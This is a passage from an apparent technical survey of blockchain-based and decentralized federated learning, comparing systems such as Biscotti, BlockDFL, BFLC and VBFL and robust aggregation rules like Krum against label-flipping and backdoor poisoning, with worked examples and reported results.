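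FLock separates the roles, with the aggregators working outside the blockchain under the $3f+1$ rule and the blockchain handling deposits, rewards and the opening and closing of the channel. However, Chen and colleagues assume that the aggregators follow the protocol and only try to learn private information from what they receive. Their measurements are therefore better evidence of speed and crash tolerance than of resistance to aggregators that actively cheat.

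### Gossip between neighbours

Clients can also do without a common aggregator. In gossip learning, each client exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages the models it receives. *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) describes the basic cycle, in which all nodes start with initial parameters, train locally, send their models to their neighbours and combine the models they receive. Repeated exchanges spread information across the whole network.

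A small example shows how local averages approach the global one. Four clients, each with a one-parameter model, form a ring. Three hold 0 and the fourth holds 0.40, so the overall mean is 0.10. In each exchange, every client averages its own value with those of its two neighbours. After one exchange, the fourth client and its neighbours hold 0.133, and the client opposite still holds 0. After two, the fourth client holds 0.133 and the other three hold 0.089. Further exchanges bring all four closer to 0.10, although no one collects all the values in one place.

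Such a system can keep running after a single crash, but its resilience depends on which clients are connected to each other. Gabrielli and colleagues note that if the clients form a line and one in the middle fails, the network splits in two until that client returns. Connecting every client to every other prevents this but takes many more messages. With 50 clients, a full exchange takes $50 \times 49 = 2{,}450$ messages, while a server needs only 50 uploads and 50 downloads. Sparse networks send fewer messages but spread information more slowly, and clients with very different data may settle on different models. This is sometimes useful, since a hospital may prefer a model that suits its own patients. A group that needs one agreed model, for example to submit to a regulator, would have to add a way to choose it.

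Gossip can also expose some clients to more malicious updates than robust aggregation can handle. Robust aggregation rules typically assume that fewer than half, or fewer than a third, of the updates come from attackers. A central server that samples widely may meet that condition, but a client in a gossip network may have mostly malicious neighbours even if attackers are rare overall. *FedSharp* (2026) studies a ring in which each node updates its model in turn and sends it to several nodes ahead of it. The analysis allows a limited number of Byzantine nodes, placed at random around the ring. Random placement makes it unlikely that attackers will surround a victim, as they might if they could choose their positions.

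Some gossip systems also reintroduce a central authority. GossipFL reduces traffic by having each client exchange a heavily compressed update with one partner per round, but Gabrielli and colleagues point out that a central entity assigns the partners. If that entity fails, clients could presumably choose partners at random and lose only some speed, so GossipFL depends on it much less than standard federated learning depends on the server that computes the global model.

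### When a ledger is worth its cost

Replicated servers and gossip do not automatically leave a record that outsiders can check. Gabrielli and colleagues argue that a blockchain should be an optional component of federated learning, and that auditability, accountability and the settlement of payments can justify one. Suppose several competing banks train a fraud detector together and the model deteriorates. If each update is signed and its hash is on a shared ledger, a bank cannot later deny having sent it or substitute a harmless version, and no single bank can secretly edit the history. Investigators can then tell which file to examine, but they still need the file itself and a way to judge it.

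A central server could provide much of this evidence with less overhead by keeping a signed log and publishing its hashes. A blockchain is easier to justify when the participants cannot agree on who should run the log, or when recorded contributions must trigger payments automatically. It is harder to justify when one organisation owns all the machines, because that organisation would control what the nodes agree on.

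Research appears to have moved in the same direction. Of the 35 systems that Gabrielli and colleagues selected for their survey, 12 use a blockchain. Those 12 date mostly from 2019 to 2022, while work on direct exchange between clients continued to grow through 2025. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that researchers came to see a blockchain as a tool for particular requirements, and found its overhead hard to justify where slow connections and unequal devices were the main problem. They do not take the shift as proof that the blockchain approach failed. Their selection criteria excluded hybrid systems, so the count does not cover every use of a blockchain in federated learning.

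### More readers for every update

Removing the server also changes who can see the updates. In ordinary federated learning without secure aggregation, one operator receives them all. In a gossip network, a client's neighbours see its model. In BlockFL and BLADE-FL, everyone who can read the ledger sees every client's update in every round. Having no outside miners keeps third parties away from the models, which *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL) with Lazy Clients* presents as a privacy benefit. But each client now has the access that only the server had, and the other clients may be competitors.

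Keeping models off the chain does not necessarily solve this because, as Gabrielli and colleagues note, participants throughout the network often still have to retrieve the files to validate and audit them. The record is also permanent, so even if attackers cannot reconstruct a client's data today, they could try better methods on old updates in the future. Permanence can also conflict with data-protection law, which in some circumstances gives people the right to have their data erased. If the ledger holds only hashes, the group can at least delete the files the hashes refer to, though this only works if nobody has kept a copy.

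Encryption restores privacy but makes checking harder. DeSCo-FL encrypts each update so that only the aggregator can read it, which means the other clients can't verify the average. Akram and colleagues use an enclave for both privacy and checking, so users must trust the hardware. SecureBFL has clients split each parameter into random shares that add up to the true value. A client with the value 0.07 might send out 0.51, −0.80 and 0.36, and no single share would reveal anything about the original. The blockchain nodes see only the combined model of each cluster, which also hides an attacker's update.

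DeepChain, another system in the survey by Gabrielli and colleagues, comes closer to combining privacy with public checking. Participants submit encrypted gradients that several key-holders must decrypt together, and attach proofs that the gradients were processed correctly. The protocol is complicated and uses heavy cryptography, and the proofs do not cover the quality of the data behind an update.

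## Committees that compare updates with one another

Honest clients with similar data tend to send similar updates, so an update that differs greatly from the rest is some evidence of poisoning, even without access to the clients' data. Several blockchain systems therefore appoint a small committee in each round to compare the updates and leave out such outliers. Many of these systems use a rule called Krum or one of its variants.

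### Krum and Multi-Krum

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed Krum for a system of $n$ clients, up to $f$ of which may be Byzantine. They first proved that a single Byzantine client can defeat any fixed weighted average by model replacement.

An obvious alternative, picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, withstands one attacker but not two. Suppose eight of ten clients send honest updates of 0.06 to 0.13, and the other two are attackers working together. One sends −5, which pulls the mean of all ten updates far from the honest values. The other sends that mean, −0.471. Its total squared distance to the others is about 23.1, while every honest update has a total of at least 25.9, almost all of it from the distance to −5. The rule therefore picks −0.471.

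Krum avoids this by ignoring the most distant updates. It gives each update $u_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to $u_i$, and it selects the update with the lowest score. With $n = 10$ and $f = 2$, each score covers six neighbours. The attacker's −0.471 then scores about 1.86, and an honest update of 0.09 scores 0.0028.

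In the earlier example, nine honest clients sent 0.06 to 0.14 and a single attacker sent −5. With $f = 1$, each score covers seven neighbours, so the update 0.10 scores

$$2\,(0.01^2 + 0.02^2 + 0.03^2) + 0.04^2 = 0.0044$$

The seven nearest neighbours of −5 are between 5.06 and 5.12 away, so its score is about 181. The updates 0.09 and 0.11 also score 0.0044, and Krum breaks such ties by choosing the client with the lowest identification number.

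Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = n - f = 9$, it drops −5 from the example and averages the nine honest updates, which gives 0.10. Both rules compare every pair of updates, so doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the computation.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum still makes progress if $2f + 2 < n$, which allows at most three attackers among ten clients. The proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and vary little compared with the size of the true gradient. Non-IID data violate the first assumption, and the second can fail near the end of training, when the gradient shrinks and malicious updates can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation among honest ones.

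The usual form of Multi-Krum went without a proof for years. Blanchard and colleagues analysed a slower version, which runs Krum again after removing each selected update, and left the version that scores the updates only once as an open problem. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, solved it. They judge a rule $F$ by its robustness coefficient

$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert F(u_1, \dots, u_n) - \bar{u}_H \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert u_i - \bar{u}_H \rVert^2}$$

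where $H$ is the set of $n-f$ honest clients and $\bar{u}_H$ is the mean of their updates. The numerator is the squared error of the rule's result, the denominator is the variance of the honest updates, and "sup" stands for the worst case over all possible updates. With 30 attackers among 100 clients and $m = n-f$, their bounds place Multi-Krum's coefficient between 3 and 7.8. The result could therefore lie up to 2.8 times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update does. For Krum, the upper bound is 10.2, a little tighter than the 10.5 that follows from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). Since the permitted error grows with the variance of the honest updates, the guarantee weakens when clients hold different kinds of data.

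Other robust rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across all clients. The trimmed mean drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the example with one attacker, trimming one value at each end removes −5 and 0.14 and leaves a mean of 0.095, the same as the median. If attackers are a minority, the median always stays within the range of the honest values. Krum scores each update as a whole, so a large change to a few parameters among millions may barely affect the score.

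Blanchard and colleagues assumed that a reliable server would apply the rule.

### A round of Biscotti

*Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018) gives the server's job to the clients, called peers. As in BLADE-FL, the peers keep the ledger themselves, but in each round small committees of peers verify and aggregate the others' updates. The later journal version keeps this design and adds further tests.

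Training starts from a first block that a trusted authority distributes to all peers. It contains the initial model, the number of rounds, and each peer's public key and starting stake. Stake in Biscotti is a score for useful work. In the experiments, each peer started with 10 points and earned 5 more whenever it contributed to the accepted total or sat on one of the two committees. Shayan and colleagues assume that honest peers always hold at least 70% of the stake.

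A peer's chance of serving on a committee also depends on its stake. Each peer owns a section of an imaginary ring, with a length proportional to its stake. Hashing the latest block gives a point on the ring, and the owner of that point gets the first seat. Hashing the result again gives the next point, and so on until both committees are full. Every peer can work out the same list of members, but nobody can predict it before the latest block exists. Splitting stake among many identities doesn't help an attacker, because the identities together own the same length of the ring. Committee members do not submit updates in the round in which they serve.

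The verifiers have to compare updates, but they could run a gradient inversion attack on any update they saw in plain form. Each of the remaining peers therefore adds random noise to its update before showing it to them. The aggregators later combine the updates without the noise, so the noise does not reduce the model's accuracy. If peers chose their own noise, they could use it to hide a malicious update. A peer with an update of −5 could add noise of 5.10 and show the verifiers a harmless-looking 0.10, and −5 would still go into the model.

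Biscotti therefore requires all peers to generate their noise for every round before training starts and to publish commitments to it in the first block. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that binds its author to a number without revealing it. No one can tailor the noise to a particular update, because updates depend on global models that do not exist yet. Each client also has to use noise from other peers, which it selects with a verifiable random function. This function computes a random-looking number from the client's secret key and the hash of the latest block, along with a proof that the client computed it correctly. This prevents clients from choosing who supplies their noise and suppliers from predicting whose update they will mask.

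A malicious noise supplier could commit to zero noise and collude with a malicious verifier to see a client's real update, so each client uses several suppliers. According to Shayan and colleagues, attackers need at least 15% of the stake to succeed against a client with three suppliers. With ten suppliers, the attack fails even if the attackers hold half of the stake.

Each client sends the verifiers its masked update, along with commitments to the real update and to the noise. The commitments have a convenient property: the product of two commitments is the commitment to the sum of the two numbers. If $C$ stands for a commitment, $u$ for the update and $z_1, \dots, z_k$ for the noise, a verifier can therefore check that

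$$C(u + z_1 + \dots + z_k) = C(u)\, C(z_1) \cdots C(z_k)$$

This check confirms that the masked update is the real update plus the promised noise, without revealing either. Once a verifier has 70 masked updates, it runs Multi-Krum, assuming that up to 33 are malicious. Multi-Krum scores each update by its distance from its 35 nearest neighbours, and the verifier signs the commitments to the 37 updates with the lowest scores. A client needs signatures from a majority of the verifiers.

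In Biscotti, clients that pass use polynomials to split their real updates into secret shares for the aggregators. Just as two points determine a straight line, $d+1$ points determine a polynomial of degree $d$. A client encodes an update of length $d$ as such a polynomial and distributes $2(d+1)$ points on it equally among the aggregators, so half of them could reconstruct the update if they colluded. Honest aggregators instead each add up the shares they have received from different clients. These sums are points on the polynomial that encodes the total of all the updates, so by pooling them the aggregators recover only that total.

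The new block contains the total, the resulting global model, the commitments to the individual updates, the verifiers' signatures and the new stakes. Any peer can check the addition without seeing the other peers' updates, by multiplying the commitments together and comparing the product with a commitment to the published total. DeSCo-FL does not allow this. Excluding harmful updates still depends on Multi-Krum and the honesty of the verifiers.

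### Biscotti against flipped labels

Shayan and colleagues ran Biscotti on 20 virtual machines in six parts of the world, each hosting several peers. They trained two very small models for 100 rounds. One was a softmax regression with 7,850 parameters that recognised handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The other was a logistic regression with 25 parameters that predicted which customers would miss a credit card payment. In the main test, 30 of 100 peers were malicious and mislabelled every 1 as a 7, or every default as a non-default. Ordinary federated learning had difficulty converging under this attack. Biscotti ended with about the same test error as federated learning without attackers, but took more rounds.

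With 30% malicious peers, the result depended on how many updates the verifiers sampled. The attack succeeded completely when they sampled 20% or 40% of the updates, but when they sampled 70%, the model misclassified only 13% of the targeted digits. Shayan and colleagues explain that a large sample keeps attackers from forming a majority in it. This can be only part of the reason, because a random sample of 40 updates would contain a malicious majority in far fewer than 1% of rounds. The malicious peers all trained on the same false data, which probably made their updates resemble one another and lowered their scores. With 40% malicious peers, the attack succeeded completely at every sample size.

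These tests also made the verifiers' work easier than it would be in practice. The verifiers waited for every update to arrive and then all drew the same random sample. In normal operation, each verifier takes the first 70 updates it receives, and Shayan and colleagues concede that attackers may race to fill the sample. If all 30 malicious peers in a network of 100 submitted first, their updates would make up 43% of the sample.

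The masking noise weakens the filter too. Lower values of a parameter called ε add more noise and give better privacy. In tests with 30% malicious peers, Multi-Krum worked well when ε was 2 or more and stopped working when it was 1 or less. Heavy noise pushes all the updates far apart, so a poisoned one no longer stands out. Biscotti sets ε to 2 by default, which leaves little room for stronger privacy.

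Theoretical guarantees provide limited reassurance at these settings. Shayan and colleagues cite a guarantee for Multi-Krum, but their verifiers score the updates only once, and Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that this version is robust. With 33 attackers among 70 updates, their bounds put the robustness coefficient between 8.25 and about 54, so in the worst case Multi-Krum's result could be at least 2.9 times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update is, and possibly 7.3 times.

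The experiments also divided the data evenly, so every honest peer held a similar sample. Shayan and colleagues acknowledge that Multi-Krum could reject an honest peer with unusual data, such as one with images of only one digit. Later work has measured this weakness. Biscotti can replace Multi-Krum with another filter, as long as that filter needs only the current round's updates.

### How often attackers control the committee

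If attackers win a majority of the verifiers' seats, they can sign their accomplices' updates and reject everyone else's. Shayan and colleagues estimated how often this would happen. Suppose that attackers hold a fraction $s$ of the stake and win each of the $k$ seats with probability $s$. They then have a majority with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=\lfloor k/2 \rfloor + 1}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, s^i (1-s)^{k-i}$$

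With 30% of the stake and three verifiers, this comes to

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

so attackers control more than one round in five. In a committee of 26 they need 14 seats, and the probability falls to about 0.0094. Shayan and colleagues recommend 26 verifiers because their training lasted 100 rounds, and they wanted the probability per round to be below 0.01. But small risks accumulate, and the chance that attackers control at least one of the 100 rounds is

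$$1 - (1 - 0.0094)^{100} \approx 0.61$$

The formula overstates the risk somewhat, because it allows one peer to win several seats in the same committee. If the members are 26 different peers drawn from 200 with equal stakes, attackers have a 0.57% chance of a majority in any one round and a 43% chance of getting at least one over 100 rounds. The committee would need about 74 verifiers to keep the risk given by the formula below 1% for the whole of training. If the aggregators' committee were equally large, only 52 of the 200 peers would be left to train the model.

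The experiments broadly agree with these figures. With three verifiers, malicious peers often controlled the committee, and the attack's success rate fluctuated before settling at a low level. Honest peers' share of the stake rose from 70% to 87% over the 100 rounds, which by the same formula lowers the chance of a hostile majority from 21.6% to 4.6%. In a second experiment, with 26 verifiers and 200 peers, Biscotti converged in as many rounds as federated learning did without attackers. The model misclassified less than 24.9% of the targeted digits after the first five rounds.

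Label flipping is an easy test to pass, however, because later honest updates can repair the damage from one bad round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in just one round, and even a 43% chance of losing control once would be serious against such an attack. Shayan and colleagues' study excluded backdoors and attackers who adapt their updates to evade Multi-Krum.

Honest stake is not guaranteed to grow either. A committee controlled by attackers approves their malicious updates and so awards them stake, which gives them more seats later. Shayan and colleagues also admit that a peer could behave well until it has built up a large stake and then attack the system.

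### The cost of masking, voting and sharing

With 200 honest peers and committees of 26, Biscotti took 266.7 minutes to train the digit classifier for 100 rounds, almost 13 times as long as ordinary federated learning, which took 20.8 minutes. Both reached about 92% accuracy.

Secret sharing took most of the time. With 100 peers and committees of three, an average round lasted about 40 seconds, of which the aggregators used 29. Verification took about three seconds, and collecting the noise took less than half a second. Increasing the number of aggregators from 3 to 26 raised the time per round from about 37 to 97 seconds, because each client had to send shares to more aggregators, which then had to exchange their sums.

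Increasing the number of verifiers from 3 to 26 raised the time to 59 seconds. Each verifier ran Multi-Krum on a different set of 70 updates and approved 37 of them. With more verifiers, a majority less often approved the same 35 updates, the number the aggregators wait for. When there was no such agreement, the aggregators waited until a 90-second time limit expired. Lowering the required number would shorten the wait, but fewer honest clients would contribute to each round.

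Biscotti tolerated high turnover among its peers. In the journal version, Shayan and colleagues trained the credit card model with 50 peers, repeatedly shutting down one at random and adding a new one. Training succeeded with 32 replacements a minute but failed with 35, probably because too few peers stayed online long enough to supply the 35 updates that a block requires. If a verifier or aggregator disappears, the others wait for the time limit and then move on to the next round, so a crash delays training but does not stop it.

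Model size was a much tighter limit. The largest model Biscotti could train had 117,540 parameters, compared with 5.3 million in the network that Nguyen and colleagues trained with three peers. Shayan and colleagues suggest compressing the updates and adjusting the time limits, but did not test either.

### Two layers of scoring in BlockDFL

Qin, Yan and colleagues (2022) kept Biscotti's selection of committees by stake in *BlockDFL* but changed the filter. They object that Krum handles non-IID data badly and slows down when comparing many updates, so peers in BlockDFL first test individual updates on real data and use Krum only to compare a few combined updates.

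In the default setup, a hash of the latest block assigns eight of 50 participants to be aggregators and seven to be verifiers. The others train the model. To save bandwidth and make it harder to reconstruct their data, they send only the 2.5% to 15% of each update's values that are largest in magnitude, and add the rest to their next update. Working alone, each aggregator samples 15 updates, favouring clients with more stake, and tests each one on a fifth of its own data. It discards the less accurate half, picks five of the remaining updates, favouring the more accurate ones, and averages them into a candidate for the global update.

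The verifiers then compare the candidates with Krum. Their leader proposes one candidate at a time, and an honest verifier votes for it if its score is better than those of at least two thirds of all the candidates. With eight candidates, it must beat six of the other seven, so only the best two can pass. A candidate needs more than two thirds of the votes, or five out of seven, to be accepted. If none gets enough, the leader publishes an empty block and the global model stays the same. Krum gives the same scores for the same inputs, so honest verifiers that received the same candidates should agree. They would agree less often if each tested the candidates on its own data.

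Qin and colleagues tested BlockDFL on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with label flipping, and also gave the attackers committee seats. Malicious aggregators combined the least accurate updates, and malicious verifiers voted against the honest choice. Without attackers, BlockDFL was about as accurate as ordinary federated learning, with 99.29% against 99.28% on MNIST and 87.41% against 87.84% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy stayed fairly steady with up to 40% malicious participants, even when the data were moderately non-IID. When Qin and colleagues ran Biscotti under the same conditions, it withstood 30% on MNIST, its main reported figure, but less than 20% on CIFAR-10, a harder task.

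The 40% figure also needs qualification, because Qin and colleagues measured accuracy only over the last fifth of the training rounds. Early on, when stakes are equal and 40% of participants are malicious, the committee formula gives attackers at least five of the seven seats in 9.6% of rounds, enough to approve a bad candidate, and at least three seats in 58% of rounds, enough to block a good one. Qin and colleagues report that BlockDFL became immune "gradually", as honest participants accumulated stake. They did not test backdoors, which attackers could plant in an early round.

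BlockDFL's reported times are much shorter than Biscotti's, partly because BlockDFL does not use secret sharing. Aggregation and verification took less than three seconds in total with a model of 1.66 million parameters, while Shayan and colleagues reported over 30 seconds for Biscotti with 7,850 parameters. The test conditions also favored BlockDFL, because Qin and colleagues ran all their participants on a single desktop computer, while Biscotti's peers communicated between continents. BlockDFL's aggregators see the individual updates, and its privacy depends on the assumption that nobody can reconstruct data from the small part of an update that clients send.

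### Clustering without a fixed number of attackers

Krum needs a value for $f$, the number of attackers, which no one in an open network knows. If the value is too low, attackers may get past the filter, and if it is too high, the filter excludes honest clients. *TITAN-FedAnil+* (Hadi, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a value by sorting the updates into groups. The system is intended for companies that train a model together on computers with little memory.

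Validators calculate the similarity between each pair of updates and group the updates with an algorithm called affinity propagation. At each step, the algorithm scores how well each update would represent each of the others and how much support it has as a representative. Eventually, a few updates emerge as representatives and the rest form clusters around them. The algorithm determines the number of clusters itself. The validators treat the main cluster as honest and leave out the smaller ones. Miners then compete by proof of work to add the resulting model to the chain.

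This replaces an assumption about the number of attackers with one about how similar the updates are. Hadi and colleagues argue that the algorithm will choose an honest representative if honest updates are in the majority and resemble each other much more than they resemble malicious ones. Non-IID data can break this condition, because several honest companies with unusual customers might form a small, separate cluster and be left out. Attackers can also break it by submitting updates that are close to the honest ones. The similarity measure compares only direction, so it would not by itself expose an update that points the right way but is far too large.

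Hadi and colleagues tested networks of 5, 15 and 20 nodes, about 20% of them malicious, on a single computer with 8 GB of memory. With 15 nodes, accuracy after 25 rounds was 65.71%, compared with 48.98% for the older system on which theirs is based. With 20 nodes, accuracy peaked at 81% over 50 rounds, while the older system ran out of memory and stalled in the third round. The comparison therefore shows that the new system uses memory better, but not how much of the improvement is due to clustering rather than the other changes. Hadi and colleagues also give two different figures for accuracy with five nodes (65.71% and 44.56%) and for the older system's accuracy on a set of handwritten characters (78.4% and 71.0%).

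The system also saves time when a node joins late or returns after a failure. Such a node normally downloads and checks the whole chain, which took more than 150 seconds in the older system. In TITAN-FedAnil+, the miner of each block signs the current global model, and a returning node accepts the latest one after checking that signature, which takes 2.1 seconds. The signature identifies the miner that published the model, but a node that skips the history has not checked whether the miner combined the right updates.

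## Testing models on held-out data before accepting them

A validator can also judge an update by its effect on the model. It applies the update to the global model, runs the result on held-out data (labelled examples that nobody used for training) and counts the correct answers. If $A(w)$ is the accuracy of a model with parameters $w$, the simplest rule accepts an update $u$ when

$$A(w_t) - A(w_t + u) \le \tau$$

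where $\tau$ is the largest drop in accuracy that the validator tolerates. Unlike Krum, this rule does not require honest updates to resemble one another. An unusual update can pass if the model still works, and attackers gain nothing by sending near-identical updates. BlockDFL's aggregators use a test of this kind as a first filter. Other systems rely on it as their main defence, so the choice of test data matters more.

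### Committees that score with their own data

*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes BFLC, in which committee members test updates on their own training data. In each round, most active devices train and send their updates to the committee, whose members do not train. Each member measures the accuracy of every updated model, and the update's score is the median of these measurements. Suppose that three honest members of a committee of five measure 12%, 14% and 15% for a poisoned update, while two accomplices report 100%. The update's score is 15%, whereas the mean would be 48%.

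The committee records each acceptable update in its own block. Once $k$ updates are recorded, a smart contract triggers aggregation, and the new global model goes into the next block. The model for round $t$ is therefore always in block $t(k+1)$, where any device can find it without searching the ledger. A new committee, chosen from the devices whose updates passed, then takes over. With $P$ devices training and $Q$ on the committee, a round takes $P \times Q$ tests, compared with about $(P+Q)^2$ if every device tested every update. For $P = 54$ and $Q = 36$, that is 1,944 tests instead of about 8,100.

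Li and colleagues argue that an honest majority on the first committee protects all later ones, because a malicious update needs the support of more than half the committee and only devices with accepted updates can join the next one. But attackers could train honestly until they had won enough seats. Li and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 participants, this becomes a noticeable risk only if more than half are malicious. That is roughly true of committees with hundreds of members, but the committee in their attack experiment had 18. By the formula used for Biscotti, attackers would win a majority of those 18 seats in about 2% of rounds if they made up 30% of the candidates, and in about 13% if they made up 40%.

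The experiments simulated 900 devices classifying handwritten characters into 62 classes, with non-IID data. Without attackers, BFLC reached 89.3% to 90.0% accuracy, slightly below the 90.0% to 90.4% of ordinary federated learning. Attackers then added random noise to their updates, and those on the committee gave one another scores of 90% to 100%. BFLC withstood a much larger share of attackers than plain averaging or the coordinate-wise median. However, random noise ruins accuracy, so it is the easiest kind of attack for this test to catch. Li and colleagues did not try flipped labels or backdoors.

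### Validators that train a model for comparison

In *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus*, Chen, Asif and colleagues (2021) tried the simple accuracy rule, but it did not work. Their system, VBFL, reassigns 20 devices in each round, 12 to train, five to validate and three to mine. Three of the devices were malicious and added random noise to their models. No threshold separated their models from the honest ones, because honest models also lost a lot of accuracy. A global model combines what many devices have learned, and training it further on one device's small dataset lowers its accuracy until the next round of averaging restores it.

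Chen and colleagues therefore gave the validators a fairer benchmark. Each validator $v$ trains the global model for one pass over its own data, so that its copy suffers a similar drop. It then votes against client $k$ if

$$A_v(w^v) - A_v(w^k) > 0.08$$

where $w^v$ is the validator's model, $w^k$ is the client's, and $A_v$ is accuracy on the validator's test data. If the validator's model scores 90%, a client's model passes with 85% and fails with 70%. An update enters the global model if it has at least as many votes for it as against it, and the other devices blacklist a client that loses the vote six rounds in a row.

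With three malicious devices, VBFL reached 87% accuracy on MNIST, 7.4 times the figure for ordinary federated learning, which did little better than guessing. The accuracy barely changed when the malicious devices also reversed their votes as validators, but it was about ten percentage points lower than without attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the loss of the malicious devices' data, which made up 15% of the total. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they had assigned the images at random, so the remaining 85% were a representative sample. The validators may also have rejected some honest updates or accepted some noisy ones.

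Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.08 from a plot of 30 rounds in which they already knew which devices were malicious. They acknowledge that real validators would not know this and suggest that each could learn a threshold from its own past results, but they did not test the idea. *Robust softmax aggregation on blockchain based federated learning with convergence guarantee* (2023) criticises the fixed threshold and the use of IID data, and notes that malicious validators behaved honestly in all but one experiment. All the validators used the complete MNIST test set, so the experiments did not show what happens when their test data differ.

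VBFL also uses the votes to choose miners. A client whose update passes the vote earns a reward proportional to its number of training examples and epochs. The winning block in each round comes from the miner with the highest accumulated reward. No malicious miner won a round in three runs. When proof of work chose the winner instead, malicious miners won six rounds in one run and ten in another. However, the rewards depend on figures that clients report themselves, so a client could gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

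LBFL, a later system by Qiao and colleagues, has the same weakness. According to *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026), a validation committee trains for one epoch (one pass over the data) to judge each client's contribution and sends its votes to a single miner, which reduces communication. A client's reputation depends on how much its updates improve the global model, but also on its number of examples and training epochs, which other participants cannot easily verify.

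### Pools that compete on accuracy

In BytoChain, several verifiers test models in parallel, and the nodes accept a block only if its model meets an accuracy threshold, a rule called proof of accuracy. Such thresholds are hard to choose because one low enough for the early rounds, when every model is poor, can let through a damaged model later. A competition avoids this problem by accepting the best candidate.

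*Proof of Federated Learning* (2019) introduced such a competition to save energy by replacing the puzzles of proof of work with model training. It builds on the way cryptocurrency miners often work in pools, much as clients gather around an aggregator. In the version that García-Márquez and colleagues later tested, each pool has one miner and its own group of clients. The clients train the current global model, and the miner averages their updates. The miners then compare their models' accuracy on an agreed test set, and the other miners check the winner's result. The winning model becomes the starting point for every pool in the next round.

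This discards much of the training, including two thirds of each round's work when there are three equal pools. Each miner is also a central aggregator for its own pool and can submit any model that scores well, however it was made. *A Platform-Free Proof of Federated Learning Consensus Mechanism for Sustainable Blockchains* (2022) automates the competition with one smart contract that ranks the models and another that pays the rewards. It also lets miners with different data and network speeds sort themselves into pools.

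Competition can protect against poisoning because pools do not exchange updates during a round. An attacker can therefore spoil only one candidate, and a clean pool should win. But this requires a clean pool, and attackers do not have to be numerous to reach all of them. Suppose that $a$ attackers are scattered at random over three equal pools and all take part. The chance that at least one pool has no attacker is approximately

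$$3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^a - 3\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^a$$

With five attackers, this is 38%. With ten, it is 5%, even if there are 200 clients in total. If attackers can choose their pools, three are enough.

### Plain chains, competing pools and Krum under attack

García-Márquez and colleagues at the University of Granada compared this competition with an ordinary server and with conventional blockchains. They used three sets of images: 280,000 handwritten digits from EMNIST, 70,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST and 60,000 colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They divided 200 clients among three miners for EMNIST and Fashion MNIST, and 100 clients between two miners for CIFAR-10. They set aside a fifth of each official test set for the competition (8,000 images for EMNIST and 2,000 for each of the others) and measured the final results on the rest.

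The attackers either changed labels at random to damage the model or planted a backdoor triggered by a small pattern, such as a black pixel or a white square. They could amplify their updates by model replacement. One scenario had a single attacker, and the other had as many attackers as miners, with one in every pool. García-Márquez and colleagues also tested Krum and the trimmed mean on an ordinary server, and combined competing pools with Krum in a system they call Krum Federated Chain.

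The table gives the percentage of trigger-carrying images that the final model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Each dataset has ten classes, so a model that ignores the trigger should score about 10%. A range means that García-Márquez and colleagues give two different figures for the same test.

| System | One attacker: EMNIST | One attacker: Fashion MNIST | One attacker: CIFAR-10 | All pools attacked: EMNIST | All pools attacked: Fashion MNIST | All pools attacked: CIFAR-10 |
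|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | 99.9 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.7 |
| Proof-of-work or proof-of-stake chain | 99.9 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Server with trimmed mean | 99.9 | 99.9 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 30.4 | 8.2 |
| Server with Krum | 9.7 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Competing pools | 9.8 | 7.9–8.7 | 9.2–11.6 | 100 | 81.9–99.8 | 85.3–89.7 |
| Competing pools with Krum | 9.6 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

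The conventional blockchains resisted the backdoor no better than the server did. In both designs, one node averages all the updates by the same rule, and the chain changes only which node does it. The chains also did not reliably protect against random labels. With one attacker, their final accuracy was 10% on EMNIST (89% for the server), 10% on Fashion MNIST (83%) and 69% on CIFAR-10 (29%). Accuracy fluctuated widely between rounds under this attack, so these figures do not prove that either design is better.

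With a single attacker, competing pools kept out the backdoor and reached 99%, 91% and 96% accuracy under the random-label attack. With an attacker in every pool, there was no clean candidate to choose. The backdoor then worked on more than 80% of images with the trigger in every dataset, and random labels reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 56%.

Adding Krum inside each pool restored the defence. When every pool was attacked with random labels, accuracy was 99%, 87% and 89%. But Krum on an ordinary server blocked the backdoor equally well, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the aggregation rule. When every pool faced a backdoor attack, ordinary accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points higher with pools than with Krum alone. The pools can also save some computation, because each miner compares only its own clients' updates. Comparing the updates of all 200 clients takes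 19,900 pairwise comparisons, while three separate pools need about 6,600 in total.

These experiments set Krum to expect one attacker, exactly the number in each pool. García-Márquez and colleagues did not measure communication costs, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated backdoors might get through. On EMNIST, the trimmed mean oddly failed against one attacker but succeeded against three, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

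### Other measures and other aggregation rules

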